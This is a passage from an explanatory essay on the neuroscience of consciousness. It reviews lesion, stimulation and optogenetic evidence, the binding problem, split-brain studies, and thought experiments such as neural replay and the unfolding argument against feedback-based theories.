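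Odegaard and colleagues attribute these small effects to how the prefrontal cortex encodes information. Many prefrontal neurons have mixed selectivity, and the code is spread over a wide region, so partial damage should have little effect. The invented colour area is likewise still 92 percent accurate after losing half its neurons. Most of the patients also had damage on only one side, and the other side may have taken over. This defence is reasonable, but it rules out most of the available evidence, because only nearly complete damage to both sides would then test the theory.

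The frontal cortex may also matter for the level of consciousness. *Inactivation of Prefrontal Cortex Delays Emergence From Sevoflurane Anesthesia* reports that inactivating the prefrontal cortex in animals delayed their waking, while inactivating the parietal cortex did not. If the result holds in people, the front of the brain helps them wake up, but that would not show that it contributes to what they see once they are awake.

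### Electrodes in awake patients

In the 1930s and 1940s Penfield stimulated the cortex of awake patients with epilepsy to find areas for language and thought that he should not cut. The patients could tell him whether they experienced anything. *A little history goes a long way* points out that earlier experimenters, who had stimulated monkeys, could only guess whether the animals did.

Doctors still use the method, passing a current of a few thousandths of an ampere between two neighbouring electrodes and asking whether the patient notices any change. On some trials they only pretend to switch on the current, and patients then almost never report an effect. *Understanding the neural bases of bodily self-consciousness* lists effects of real stimulation, including flashes of light, voices, warmth, tingling, and feelings of falling or of leaving one's body.

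Raccah, Block and Fox review the effects of stimulating different brain areas in *Does the Prefrontal Cortex Play an Essential Role in Consciousness?* (2021). In one analysis of 1,537 sites in 67 patients, stimulation had a noticeable effect at about 67 percent of sites in areas that serve a single sense or movement, such as the primary visual cortex. Stimulation at the very front of the prefrontal cortex had no noticeable effect.

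Stimulation of the fusiform face area can make a face look distorted to the patient. Pictures of faces activate large parts of the temporal and occipital lobes on both sides, but in an experiment that Boly and colleagues describe, only stimulation of the right fusiform face area disrupted face perception. Much of the other activity may carry information about faces without being necessary for seeing them.

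Raccah and colleagues argue that if the prefrontal cortex has a general role in perception, as some theories claim, stimulating it should cause similar distortions. If it holds a second copy of the face, changing the copy should change the face the patient sees. If it holds pointers to the content or broadcasts it, interference should make the face fade or let something else into consciousness. Patients almost never report any of these effects. One patient said the doctor's face kept changing, once without glasses and once with a hat, but had already seen imaginary faces while looking at the doctor's coat.

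The effects that do occur at the front of the brain are usually unrelated to what the patient is looking at. In 22 patients, stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, had an effect at 17 percent of 172 sites. The effect was often a smell or a taste. Stimulation near the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner side of the frontal lobe, made two patients feel that they faced a challenge and had to push through it. One compared it to driving into a storm. Stimulating the outer side of the prefrontal cortex gave a few patients sudden thoughts and made a few see scenes or people that were not there.

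Distributed coding may partly explain why patients report no change when the other frontal sites are stimulated. Neighbouring neurons in the visual cortex tend to respond to similar things, so stimulating them together produces something like a natural pattern, and the patient sees a spot of light. Neighbouring prefrontal neurons have more varied responses, and a natural pattern there extends over a larger region. A local current may therefore produce a pattern that the rest of the brain can't interpret, while leaving most of the real pattern intact. Raccah and colleagues accept part of this explanation, but they think patients should still sometimes notice the disturbance, as they do when the orbitofrontal cortex is stimulated.

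The back of the brain has silent sites too. Stimulating the posterior cingulate cortex, on the brain's inner surface, rarely produces any effect. If a lack of effect showed that an area had no part in experience, it would rule out some of the posterior cortex as well.

Newer experiments try to find out what stimulation looks like to an animal. In *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception* (2024), researchers made neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex sensitive to light, then used light to stimulate about a cubic millimetre of it. The monkeys learned to report when this happened. A computer program then altered pictures on a screen until the monkeys reported stimulation that had not taken place. The altered pictures presumably resembled what stimulation had made the monkeys see. This method gives much richer evidence than a yes-or-no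 answer, although the evidence still comes from the animals' choices.

### Focused ultrasound

Surgeons place electrodes inside the skull only in patients who need surgery. Focused ultrasound passes through the skull and can change neural activity in healthy people, even deep in the brain. Freeman, Odegaard and colleagues (2025) explain in *Transcranial Focused Ultrasound for Identifying the Neural Substrate of Conscious Perception* that the smallest possible focus is about one wavelength across. Sound travels through tissue at about 1,500 metres a second, so at 500,000 cycles a second the wavelength is about 3 millimetres. In practice, the skull distorts the beam, and the affected region can be tens of millimetres long.

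Evidence about how ultrasound affects experience is still thin and inconsistent. In a 2016 experiment, ultrasound aimed at V1 made people see a diffuse light, but participants in a 2023 experiment saw no such light. Researchers cannot yet reliably predict whether a given setting will excite neurons or suppress them. The device can also make audible sounds, which may themselves change brain activity. In a pilot study, ultrasound seemed to rouse patients in a minimally conscious state, who show slight and irregular signs of awareness. This would be a change in the level of consciousness, and researchers have so far learned little from the method about where particular contents arise.

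### How few neurons can an animal detect?

In rodents, experimenters can stimulate chosen neurons one at a time. Houweling and Brecht (2008), in *Behavioural report of single neuron stimulation in somatosensory cortex*, tested whether a rat can detect activity in a single cell. As *What a single neuron contributes to perception and behaviour* explains, the rats first learned to lick when a weak current stimulated their cortex. On some later trials the experimenters instead made one neuron fire about 14 spikes, and on others they did nothing. The rats licked more often after single-neuron stimulation than on trials with no stimulation, but the effect was small, producing a response on 5 percent of trials on average. Stimulating cells that probably inhibit others had stronger and more variable effects than stimulating cells that probably excite them.

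The barrel cortex receives signals from the whiskers. *Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance* (Borst and Houweling, 2018) reports that strong activity in one excitatory neuron there could improve detection if the neuron was very sensitive to whisker movement.

In *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020) varied how many neurons they stimulated in the barrel cortex of mice. They made the neurons sensitive to light and aimed laser beams at chosen cells, while a microscope showed which cells became active. The mice first learned to lick for sugar water when a bright light activated a large part of the area. The researchers then gradually reduced the stimulation until it reached only small groups of neurons.

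The mice began to detect the stimulation when it activated about 14 neurons, and they performed close to their best at about 37. At 14 neurons, the rate of licking had risen only a tenth of the way from its lowest level to its highest. Each neuron fired about 10 spikes, so the 14 together fired about 140. At about 22 neurons, around the middle of the range, each additional neuron raised the probability of a lick by about 5 percentage points.

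These groups of neurons were arbitrary. With practice, the mice went from detecting stimulation of small groups on 17 percent of trials in one session to 28 percent in the next. They improved about as much when the experimenters switched to different neurons, so they had apparently learned to notice a little extra activity anywhere in the area. The experiment therefore does not show that any of those neurons represented a particular touch.

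Other experiments tested more than detection. In *Cortical layer-specific critical dynamics triggering perception* (2019), Marshel and colleagues trained mice to distinguish visual patterns by their orientation, then stimulated neurons that preferred one orientation. The mice responded as if they had seen a pattern with that orientation. Stimulating a critical number of these neurons also activated many others with related preferences, and the resulting activity resembled the response to a real pattern.

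Another group trained mice to report which side a whisker touch came from, then shone light on the barrel cortex without touching a whisker. *A latent pool of neurons silenced by sensory-evoked inhibition* (2024) measures how often the mice responded as if a whisker had been touched. Without light, they chose the side served by the targeted cortex and the other side almost equally often. With strong light, they were more than 20 percentage points more likely to choose the side served by that cortex than the other side.

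A mouse that responds to light shone into its brain as if its whisker had been touched gives better evidence of experience than one that has learned to lick whenever anything happens. But neither result proves that the mouse felt anything. In a condition called blindsight, some people with damage to V1 say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they guess what is there much more accurately than chance. After hundreds of rewarded trials, a mouse might likewise learn to act on a signal it does not experience.

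We also cannot infer how many neurons an experience needs from the number stimulated. To move the tongue, the signal has to leave the barrel cortex and reach many other cells, so fourteen neurons may start a process that involves millions. The experiments with single cells therefore do not favour Edwards. Edwards also locates experience in the signals a cell receives, and a neuron that fires changes the inputs of thousands of others.

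### From necessity to location

A part of the brain can be necessary for an experience without being where the experience occurs, just as the retina is necessary for ordinary seeing. Damage can also silence healthy areas that relied on signals from the damaged one. The loss of colour vision after damage to V4 therefore does not prove that the experience of colour occurs there.

A function's survival after damage also does not prove that the damaged area played no part in it. Another area may have already been doing the same job, or may have taken it over since. Inactivating tissue for only a few minutes leaves less time for another area to take over, but it does not remove existing redundancy.

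Stimulation has a similar weakness, which Freeman and colleagues illustrate with pain. Suppose pain arises in the anterior cingulate cortex, or in a cluster of cells in the brainstem, or only when both are active. Because the two areas excite each other, stimulating the cingulate cortex activates both and causes pain whichever hypothesis is true. To distinguish the hypotheses, an experimenter would have to activate one area while keeping the other inactive.

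The problem arises even in the primary visual cortex (V1), the best-understood part of the cortex. In *Optogenetic stimulation of the primary visual cortex drives activity in the visual association cortex*, Ortiz-Rios, Agayby and Schmid (2023) found that stimulating V1 with light also activated higher areas. If a patient sees a flash after V1 is stimulated, the flash may therefore depend on V1, on the areas it activates, or on the signals between them.

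### The intervention that would decide most

The most informative experiment would silence the whole prefrontal cortex on both sides for a few seconds while a person looked at a face, and record from the visual cortex throughout. Suppose the pattern in the visual cortex did not change. If the person said afterwards that the face had never disappeared, that would be strong evidence against versions of the workspace theory that rely on the prefrontal cortex. If the person said that the face had vanished, Zeki, Lamme, and O'Brien and Opie would have to explain why.

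Memory would complicate both results. Someone might see the face while the prefrontal cortex was silenced and fail to store the experience, or see nothing and fill in the gap later. Dennett and Kinsbourne would expect that in some cases there is no fact about which of these happened. Experimenters could reduce the problem by changing the face during the silencing and asking about it afterwards, because a person who only filled in the gap would not know about the change. But a person who did know might have registered the change unconsciously and become aware of it only when the prefrontal cortex recovered.

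No current method can silence such a large region safely and completely in people. Gibbons and colleagues plan to manipulate the prefrontal cortex in monkeys and mice and test whether they can still decode from the posterior parietal cortex what the animal is looking at. This will show whether the information survives, but the animals will also need some way to indicate what they see. Monkeys could do this by keeping their gaze on whichever picture they perceive, as Hesse and Tsao's did, as long as the experimenters spare the frontal areas that control the eyes.

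## Must the neurons behind one experience interact?

Suppose a brain has one neuron for red, one for blue, one for squares and one for circles. A red square beside a blue circle activates all four, and so does a blue square beside a red circle. Anything that receives signals only from these neurons therefore cannot tell the two scenes apart. Neuroscientists call this the binding problem. Distributed codes make it hard to avoid because they save neurons by using the same ones in many combinations.

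The brain can keep track of which colour goes with which shape only if signals about the two affect one another somewhere. Combining colour and shape into a single experience may be a different task. If it also requires those signals to interact, theories that identify experience with separate patterns of activity face a serious objection.

### Neurons for combinations

The simplest solution is to add neurons that respond to combinations of features. A neuron that fires only for a red square distinguishes the two scenes. Roelfsema (2023), in *Solving the binding problem*, notes that many neurons in the visual cortex do respond to combinations, such as red vertical lines. This solution is fast because the neurons can respond during the first sweep of signals through the visual areas.

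But giving every combination its own neuron would take far too many neurons, and it would not solve the whole problem. A neuron that responds to zebras fires for many different zebras, so its firing does not show which of the edges in view belong to the zebra being seen.

Scholte and de Haan (2025), in *Beyond binding*, suspect that the binding problem is largely an artefact of the belief that the visual cortex sorts features into separate areas. Neurons in V4 and V5 respond to more than colour and motion. Scholte and de Haan also report that a large patient study found no reliable relation between specific visual losses and damage to the supposedly specialised areas, and that the classic patients with "pure" losses usually had other visual problems too. If they are right, losing V4 or V5 affects experience less selectively than Zeki's theory suggests. If the same neurons respond to mixtures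 of colour and shape, their joint activity may already represent many combinations of the two.

*Feature binding in biological and artificial vision* (Roelfsema and Serre, 2026) defends the need for binding. Scholte and de Haan (2026) replied in a letter, also titled *Beyond binding*, which accepts that the brain needs attention and feedback when the usual regularities of nature do not help, for example when one object partly hides another. Coloured squares and circles are another example, since nothing in nature makes squares red. Their argument therefore reduces the binding problem but does not remove it.

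### Synchronised firing

Another solution uses the timing of spikes. The neurons for red and square would fire together, and those for blue and circle would fire together at other moments. This requires no extra neurons, and the brain could represent several objects at once by giving each its own timing. Crick and Koch's early proposal about oscillations of 40 to 70 cycles a second drew on this idea.

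Some early experiments supported a link between synchronised firing and perception. Gray and colleagues found that neurons in the visual cortex of cats synchronised more strongly when they responded to one long bar than when they responded to two shorter ones. Fries and colleagues showed a different picture to each of a cat's eyes, and found stronger synchrony among V1 neurons responding to the picture that dominated perception.

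Roelfsema reviews the evidence that has accumulated since then and concludes that synchrony does not bind features. Synchrony at these frequencies fades within a few millimetres of cortex, but the V1 neurons that respond to a giraffe's head and legs may be centimetres apart. Delays between areas are also a problem. Spikes in the second visual area, V2, lag about 3 milliseconds behind those in V1. After four such delays, neurons would fire 12 milliseconds late. That is about half of the 25-millisecond cycle at 40 cycles a second, so they might fire at the same time as the neurons for the other object.

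In a more direct test, monkeys had to follow a curve with their attention, from the point they were looking at to its far end, while ignoring a second curve. V1 neurons responding to the same curve were no more synchronised than neurons responding to different curves, although they should have been if synchrony bound the parts of a curve together. In one monkey, the neurons did not synchronise at all.

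Histed and Maunsell used light to add spikes to V1 in mice. The mice detected these spikes equally well whether they arrived within a few milliseconds or over 100 milliseconds. This suggests that synchrony does not make spikes more effective, but a mouse can notice extra spikes without sorting them by object.

Some researchers still defend synchrony. Karimian, Roberts and colleagues (2026) argue in *Principles of gamma synchrony predict figure–ground perception in texture stimuli* that its limits are useful. Two groups of neurons synchronise easily if they oscillate at similar frequencies and are strongly connected. In V1, the frequency depends on contrast, and nearby neurons are more strongly connected. Synchrony should therefore group nearby patches of similar contrast and separate them from the rest of the image.

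Karimian and colleagues asked eight people to find a rectangle in a field of small striped rings. The rings varied less in contrast inside the rectangle than outside it. A one-standard-deviation increase in the variation inside the rectangle reduced the odds of a correct answer by about 44 percent, and a one-standard-deviation increase in the spacing of the rings reduced them by 23 percent. The amount of synchrony in a computer model of V1 predicted these results well.

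But the experimenters did not record from anyone's brain, and any process that groups similar neighbours might produce the same pattern of errors. Differences in firing rate within the model also predicted people's accuracy, though less strongly. The experiment makes it more plausible that synchrony helps group neighbouring parts of a surface, but it provides no evidence that synchrony connects a colour in one brain area with a shape in another, as the red square requires.

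### Attention and feedback

The psychologist Anne Treisman proposed that the brain binds features by attending to one place at a time. When a person attends to the square's location, the only colour there is red, so the brain links red to the square. This requires no special timing or extra neurons, but it is slow when there are many objects, and it fails when two objects overlap, because both are then in the attended place.

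Roelfsema's own solution is that attention selects an object and raises the firing of all the neurons that respond to its features. Suppose each of the four neurons fires 20 times a second when its feature is present, and 30 times if the feature belongs to the object the person is attending to. A person attending to the square would then have different activity in the two scenes:

| Scene | Red | Blue | Square | Circle |
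|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue circle | 30 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Blue square, red circle | 20 | 30 | 30 | 20 |

The increase in firing has to reach the right colour neuron, and feedback can direct it there. The neuron for squares can send signals back to early visual neurons that respond to the square's location. Those neurons then fire faster, and so do the colour neurons that receive their signals. In the monkeys that followed a curve, firing in V1 rose first for the beginning of the curve and later for parts further along, as if the increase were spreading through connections between neurons.

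Kirchberger and colleagues used light to silence V1 in mice just after its first response to a picture. The mice could still detect striped patches on a plain grey background, but they could no longer pick out a figure on a textured background. Later activity in V1 was therefore necessary for separating figure from background, much as Lamme's theory predicts. Lamme also thinks that feedback is necessary for any visual experience, yet the mice could do the first task without later activity in V1. On his theory, either the mice detected the patches unconsciously or feedback among other areas was enough.

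Roelfsema accepts that this mechanism can bind only one object at a time, apart from combinations that have their own neurons. While a person attends to the square, the remaining colour and shape in the table can be paired only by elimination. With three objects, two colours and two shapes would remain, so elimination would no longer work. Yet people seem to experience a whole scene at once.

### When binding goes wrong

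People sometimes combine features wrongly. In 1982 Treisman and Schmidt briefly showed people coloured shapes or letters between two digits and asked them to report the digits first. People sometimes reported one shape in the colour of another. Treisman took these "illusory conjunctions" as evidence that the brain registers features separately and needs attention to combine them.

The errors might also be guesses. Henderson and McClelland (2020), in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*, showed 18 people two letters, each in one of four colours, and asked for the colour of one. Someone guessing at random would name the other letter's colour a quarter of the time and one of the two absent colours half the time. The errors are therefore evidence of illusory conjunctions only if people name the other letter's colour more than half as often as they name absent colours.

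By this standard the errors are real, but Henderson and McClelland think researchers have confused two kinds of error. Most occur between letters that are close together, and some of these persist when the letters stay on the screen for 15 seconds. Errors of this kind probably result from crowding, the general difficulty of making out closely spaced things away from the centre of gaze. Errors between distant letters are rarer and usually require a brief display and a second task. In these experiments they depended on whether a digit was just beyond the letter, and hardly at all on where the other letter was. This pattern is hard to explain if attention is a spotlight that mixes up whatever lies inside it.

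Memory may explain part of the effect. When people reported the letter before the digits, the errors disappeared in one experiment and became less frequent in another. However, *Interactions between the fovea and the periphery shape misbinding of visual features* describes a display, invented by Wu and colleagues, that makes people pair colour and direction of motion wrongly in their peripheral vision. People can keep looking at this display, so forgetting is unlikely to explain these errors.

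Brain damage can make errors in combining features common. *A world unglued* describes a patient, RM, who often attributed the colour of one word to another. He was also very poor at saying where things were on a screen, which fits Treisman's view that features are combined by their shared location.

Binding errors change what an experience is of but do not break it into pieces. Someone who sees a red square as blue because the brain has combined the features wrongly still has one experience.

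### One object or one experience

*The Quilt of Consciousness*, a philosopher's chapter on theories of consciousness, distinguishes the binding of features into objects from the unity of experience. Binding can happen without experience. A word hidden from awareness can still make related words easier to process, which requires the brain to have put the hidden word's parts together.

Unity can also occur without this kind of binding. When the woman sees her friend and hears a bus, she experiences the face and the noise together, even though the noise is not a feature of the face. Suppose instead that one person sees only a red square and another sees only a blue circle. Both brains have bound every feature correctly, yet nobody experiences the two shapes together. Something besides correct binding must explain why the woman has a single experience of the face and the noise, while the two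 people have separate experiences.

*The Quilt of Consciousness* calls theories such as Zeki's and O'Brien and Opie's "atomist" because in them a person's whole experience consists of parts that are conscious independently. A "holist" thinks the parts are conscious only as parts of the whole. The chapter defends holism partly by arguing that atomists need a mechanism to join the separate experiences. Such a mechanism should sometimes fail and leave a patient with disconnected experiences, but neurologists know of no such condition.

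This is weaker evidence than it seems. If a patient's sight and hearing were separate experiences, signals from both could still reach the areas that control speech, and the patient could say "I see a face and hear a bus" in one sentence. O'Brien and Opie could even say that sight and hearing are normally separate experiences in everyone.

The chapter also points out that the senses affect one another before a person experiences anything. If two beeps accompany a single flash of light, people often see two flashes, so the senses do not contribute to experience independently. Results like this show that interaction changes the contents of experience, but not whether it unites them. One network can affect how another settles without the two producing a single experience, just as two people can influence each other's moods.

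### Cutting the brain in two

The best natural test of unity comes from patients whose surgeons cut the corpus callosum to treat severe epilepsy. Each hemisphere receives signals from the opposite half of the visual field. In the textbook account, a patient shown a picture on the left can pick out the matching object with the left hand but says that nothing was there, because the left hemisphere usually controls speech. Many researchers concluded that each hemisphere has its own stream of consciousness.

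*Split brain* (Pinto, Neville and colleagues, 2017) reports tests of two such patients. Neither could compare a picture on the left with one on the right. But both could report when something appeared, wherever it was in the visual field, and could indicate where or what it was much better than chance, whether they answered in speech or with either hand. The researchers concluded that the surgery had divided perception but not consciousness.

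Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) offered another explanation, cross-cueing. One hemisphere might make a small movement, perhaps of the eyes or face, from which the other can work out the answer. A movement with four possible forms can indicate one of four positions but would not convey an unfamiliar picture, so cross-cueing explains simple answers much better than detailed ones. According to Discover, both patients had undergone surgery decades earlier, so their brains might have developed other ways of exchanging information.

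*Visual integration across fixation* (2023) found that a split-brain patient did not automatically combine visual information from the two sides but could do so deliberately. The patient did not notice that anything had failed. The researchers again took this to mean that the conscious mind is one while unconscious processing is divided. But two separate streams of consciousness might also each fail to notice what they lacked.

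There are few patients to study, and the 2020 review *Split-Brain* points out that their operations differed. Surgeons cut all the direct connections between the hemispheres in some patients and only the corpus callosum in others. Deeper structures still connect the two sides in every case, so the operation reduces interaction without ending it. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) explains, each hemisphere then has some perceptions, memories and intentions of its own, and philosophers still disagree about whether the patient is one psychological being or two.

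If Pinto and colleagues are right, two sets of neurons can contribute to one experience even though they exchange too little information to compare two pictures, which would count against the view that unity requires rich interaction. If Gazzaniga is right, reducing the interaction turned one experience into two, as IIT predicts when each half is more integrated than the whole. The dispute matters less for O'Brien and Opie, who think everyone has many experiences at once, and for Edwards, who thinks a great many cells each have their own copy of the experience. Neither view requires the operation to change the number of experiences in any important way.

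### Could a field unite the parts?

A few researchers think that the brain's electromagnetic field, rather than signals between neurons, unites the parts of an experience. Pockett (2022), in *Midwifing a Science of Consciousness*, identifies experiences with particular patterns in this field. Every active neuron contributes to the field, and the contributions add up at each point in space, so they combine in a single physical thing without having to arrive at one cell. Pockett argues that experiences have too often failed to match the firing of any particular neurons or groups of neurons, and that a process is too abstract to be an experience. The theory gives a real answer to what the parts of an experience share. But the field has no sharp edge, so the theory's defenders have to say which part of the field is the woman's experience. They also need the field to affect firing, because otherwise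 nothing she said about her experience could depend on the field.

### The scattered brain

Two thought experiments test whether interaction itself matters by removing it while every neuron keeps firing as before. In Arnold Zuboff's "The Story of a Brain" (1981), a disease is destroying all of a young man's body except his nervous system, so his friends keep his brain in a bath of nutrients and use a machine to make its neurons fire as they would during pleasant experiences. After an accident splits the brain into its two hemispheres, the friends decide to keep the halves in different places. At first the halves still exchange signals, but the friends later replace these signals with devices that give each half the impulses it would have received from the other, at the right moments. They then divide the brain further, until each neuron has its own bath and its own device, far from all the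 others.

Each neuron still fires exactly as it would have in an intact brain. If the firing is the experience, the young man should still be enjoying it. Most readers find this hard to believe, but it is also hard to name the stage at which the experience would have stopped.

Gidon, Aru and Larkum, in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (2022), bring the story closer to real neuroscience. A participant sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while a machine records every spike of every neuron in her brain. The experimenters then take three steps:

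1. They play the recording back into all her neurons. An electrode in each cell controls its voltage and overrides its other inputs, so it fires exactly when it fired before. If neuron A originally made neuron B fire, the machine now makes both of them fire. The participant presses the button again, because the machine also controls the neurons that move her finger.
2. They use light to block every synapse in the brain and repeat the replay. No neuron can now affect another, but they all fire as before.
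3. They cut out her visual cortex, keep it alive and repeat the replay in both pieces. They could go on cutting until the neurons were as scattered as the young man's.

At each step, the reader has to decide whether the subject still experiences green. Anyone who thinks that spikes alone cause experience has to answer yes every time. To answer no, the reader has to name something other than spikes that the step removed.

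| Step | What it removes | Who has a reason to say that the experience ends here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neurons making one another fire | Defenders of IIT |
| 2 | Signals arriving through synapses | Edwards |
| 3 | The brain's arrangement in space | Field theorists |

The entries for IIT and field theories come from Gidon and colleagues. Edwards's view belongs at the second step because it locates experience in the signals that reach a cell's dendrites. Those signals still arrive in the first step, though they no longer determine when the cell fires.

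### Is firing enough?

Gidon and colleagues think several well-known theories don't rule out consciousness in a scattered brain. Crick and Koch looked for neurons whose firing accompanies experience, and those neurons still fire. Zeki's theory allows the removed visual cortex to experience green by itself. O'Brien and Opie identify an experience with a pattern of activity, whatever produced it, so they too seem committed to accepting the first step.

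If we accept all three steps, firing is enough for an experience wherever the neurons are, and it is unclear why they have to come from one brain. Billions of people have active neurons at any moment, and someone could choose a set of those neurons whose firing matched the pattern in the woman's visual cortex. Hardly anyone would say that this set was having an experience of her friend. O'Brien and Opie could avoid this result by requiring the neurons to belong to one network. But connections are what make neurons a network, so they would then have to say that connections matter even when they don't affect the firing.

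Gidon and colleagues also place Lamme's theory and the workspace theory among those that allow consciousness throughout. They reason that feedback or broadcasting only serves to make certain neurons fire, which the replay does anyway. Lamme and Dehaene probably do not have to accept this. For Dehaene, a content is conscious when other systems can use it, and during the replay no system uses anything. The participant's finger would press the button even if her visual neurons did not fire, and if someone asked her to name the colour, she could not answer. Two people who repeat the moves of a famous chess game from memory are not playing chess, and a replayed brain may similarly repeat the neural firing of a broadcast without broadcasting anything.

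Gidon and colleagues answer this kind of objection by comparing the brain to a stomach. If a machine replayed every muscle contraction and release of enzymes in a stomach, the stomach would still digest a pizza, and they ask why the brain should be different. One answer is that digestion is something the cells do to food, so it doesn't matter what makes them do it. If an experience consists in what neurons do to one another, the replay removes those interactions and therefore the experience. This answer describes the disagreement but does not show that experience is more like chess than like digestion.

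Those who say that the experience ends at the first step also face a difficulty. The electrodes inject only the current a neuron needs to match the recording. Suppose the participant looks at the green light again, and every neuron happens to be about to fire exactly as it did the first time. The electrodes then inject no current, and the neurons make one another fire as usual. IIT seems to imply that the machine would still end her experience, even though it does nothing, because it would have kept any difference in one neuron's state from affecting the others.

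### Silent and disabled neurons

IIT makes the same kind of claim about neurons that do not fire. Suppose all the neurons in the woman's posterior cortex fell silent but could still respond to one another. According to Tononi and his colleagues, she could still have an experience, though perhaps one without objects in it. If an experimenter disabled the same neurons so that they could not fire, she would have none, even though the neurons would be silent in both cases.

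The claim follows because, as Barrett and colleagues explain, the theory's quantities depend on both a system's current state and the causal mechanisms present at the time. In the pair of units where each copies the other correctly 75 percent of the time, integrated information is about 0.66 ibits when both are off. It is the same when one of them is on, because "off" copies as reliably as "on". If someone jams unit B so that it stays off whatever A does, both units are still off, but A no longer affects B. Cutting the link from A to B would then change nothing, so the integrated information is zero.

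This view has some merit. A black television screen shows a dark scene if the set is working and shows nothing if it is broken, although the two screens look alike. Similarly, a silent neuron for red may signal to the rest of the brain that nothing red is there only if it would have fired for something red. But this explains only why silence can carry information, while defenders of IIT make the further claim that the unused ability to fire is part of what makes the woman's present experience what it is. Zeki, Crick and Koch can say that only activity matters, but they must then accept that silencing a neuron and destroying it have the same immediate effect on experience.

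An experimenter could disable some silent neurons and ask people whether their experience changed. If those neurons would have stayed silent anyway, the rest of the brain receives the same signals, so people will give the same answer whether or not their experience changed. If the answer does change, the neurons were probably about to fire.

### The same behaviour without feedback

In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues turned this difficulty into a general objection to theories that make consciousness depend on how the parts of a system affect one another. They called it the unfolding argument and aimed it mainly at IIT and recurrent processing theory.

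A network with feedback can reuse the same units over time. For example, a single unit can remember whether a light has flashed if it turns on when the light flashes and then keeps itself on through a connection to itself. A network without feedback can do the same job for a limited time by replacing this loop with a chain of units, one for each moment, in which signals travel only forwards. Each unit turns on if the light is flashing at its moment or if the unit before it was on.

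In principle, someone could unfold a whole brain like this. If its activity changed in steps of a thousandth of a second, a minute of behaviour would take 60,000 copies of 86 billion neurons, or about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> neurons. The argument requires only that such a network be possible, even though none will ever exist.

The unfolded network would respond to everything as the original did, including giving the same reports about what it saw. According to IIT, it would have no unified experience, since its later parts never affect its earlier ones, and according to Lamme's theory, it would see nothing. Doerig and colleagues point out that scientists test theories of consciousness by comparing them with reports and other behaviour. If the unfolded network's reports count as evidence, these theories are false. If they do not, no behaviour could show that feedback matters, and science cannot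 test the theories.

Naotsugu Tsuchiya and colleagues replied that reports are not the only starting point. Each of us knows directly that we are conscious, and researchers can find out which structures go with consciousness in humans before applying the result to less familiar systems. Doerig and his co-workers objected that the unfolded network would produce the same claim to direct knowledge of its own consciousness. It would, but the reply does not depend on the network's claim. We rely on inferences from familiar cases throughout science, and it is reasonable to trust a human report more than the same words from a system built to reproduce it. But the inference cannot show which of the many features human brains share matters for consciousness, because they have spikes, synapses and fields as well as feedback.

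Marius Usher disputed that the two networks are equivalent. They may produce the same final outputs, but they need not go through the same changes over time, and they would respond differently to damage. Destroying the unit with the loop removes the memory of the flash at every moment, while destroying one unit in the chain removes it only from the moment that unit would have been active. A scientist could therefore tell the networks apart by interfering with them. This is a good reason to doubt that they are the same in every way that matters to science, but it doesn't show that the difference between them is a difference in experience.

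Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel argued in 2021 that the unfolding argument threatens any theory, including IIT, whose predictions depend on a system's internal workings, if researchers infer experience only from what the system does. For example, someone might build a system with no global workspace that gave the same answers as a person with one. The unfolding argument is therefore a poor reason to prefer the workspace theory to IIT, unless the workspace theory's defenders are willing to say that consciousness is only behaviour.

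### Which parts an experiment could settle

No report could reveal whether the participant in the replay experiences green, because the machine presses the button for her. She might afterwards remember seeing the light, but the replay could have left that memory whether or not she experienced anything. Gidon and colleagues suggest that artificial vision may provide clues. If the neurons behind an experience have to affect one another, an implant that controlled more and more of the visual cortex should eventually make sight worse. But a perfect implant would send the rest of the brain the same signals as natural vision, so the patient would describe the same scene. If an imperfect implant made sight worse, it would most likely be because it produced the wrong pattern of activity.

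Experiments can settle how human brains bind features. Researchers could change the timing of spikes in two areas without changing the number of spikes, and see whether people or animals begin to pair colours with the wrong shapes. If they did not, the case for synchrony across areas would be very weak. Silencing feedback at different moments, as Kirchberger and colleagues did in mice, can show which combinations of features depend on it. In people, such an experiment could also show whether someone who loses the feedback sees the wrong combination, separate features or nothing. Lamme's theory predicts that people without any feedback would see nothing.

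Split-brain patients offer a partial test of unity. Experimenters could study new patients in the first days after surgery, before other connections could develop, and block the small movements that one hemisphere might use to cue the other. They could show each hemisphere a different detailed picture and ask for a description that required both pictures. If patients could never give one, the hemispheres would share less than Pinto and colleagues believe. Even then, the patient might have experienced both pictures together but been unable to describe them together.
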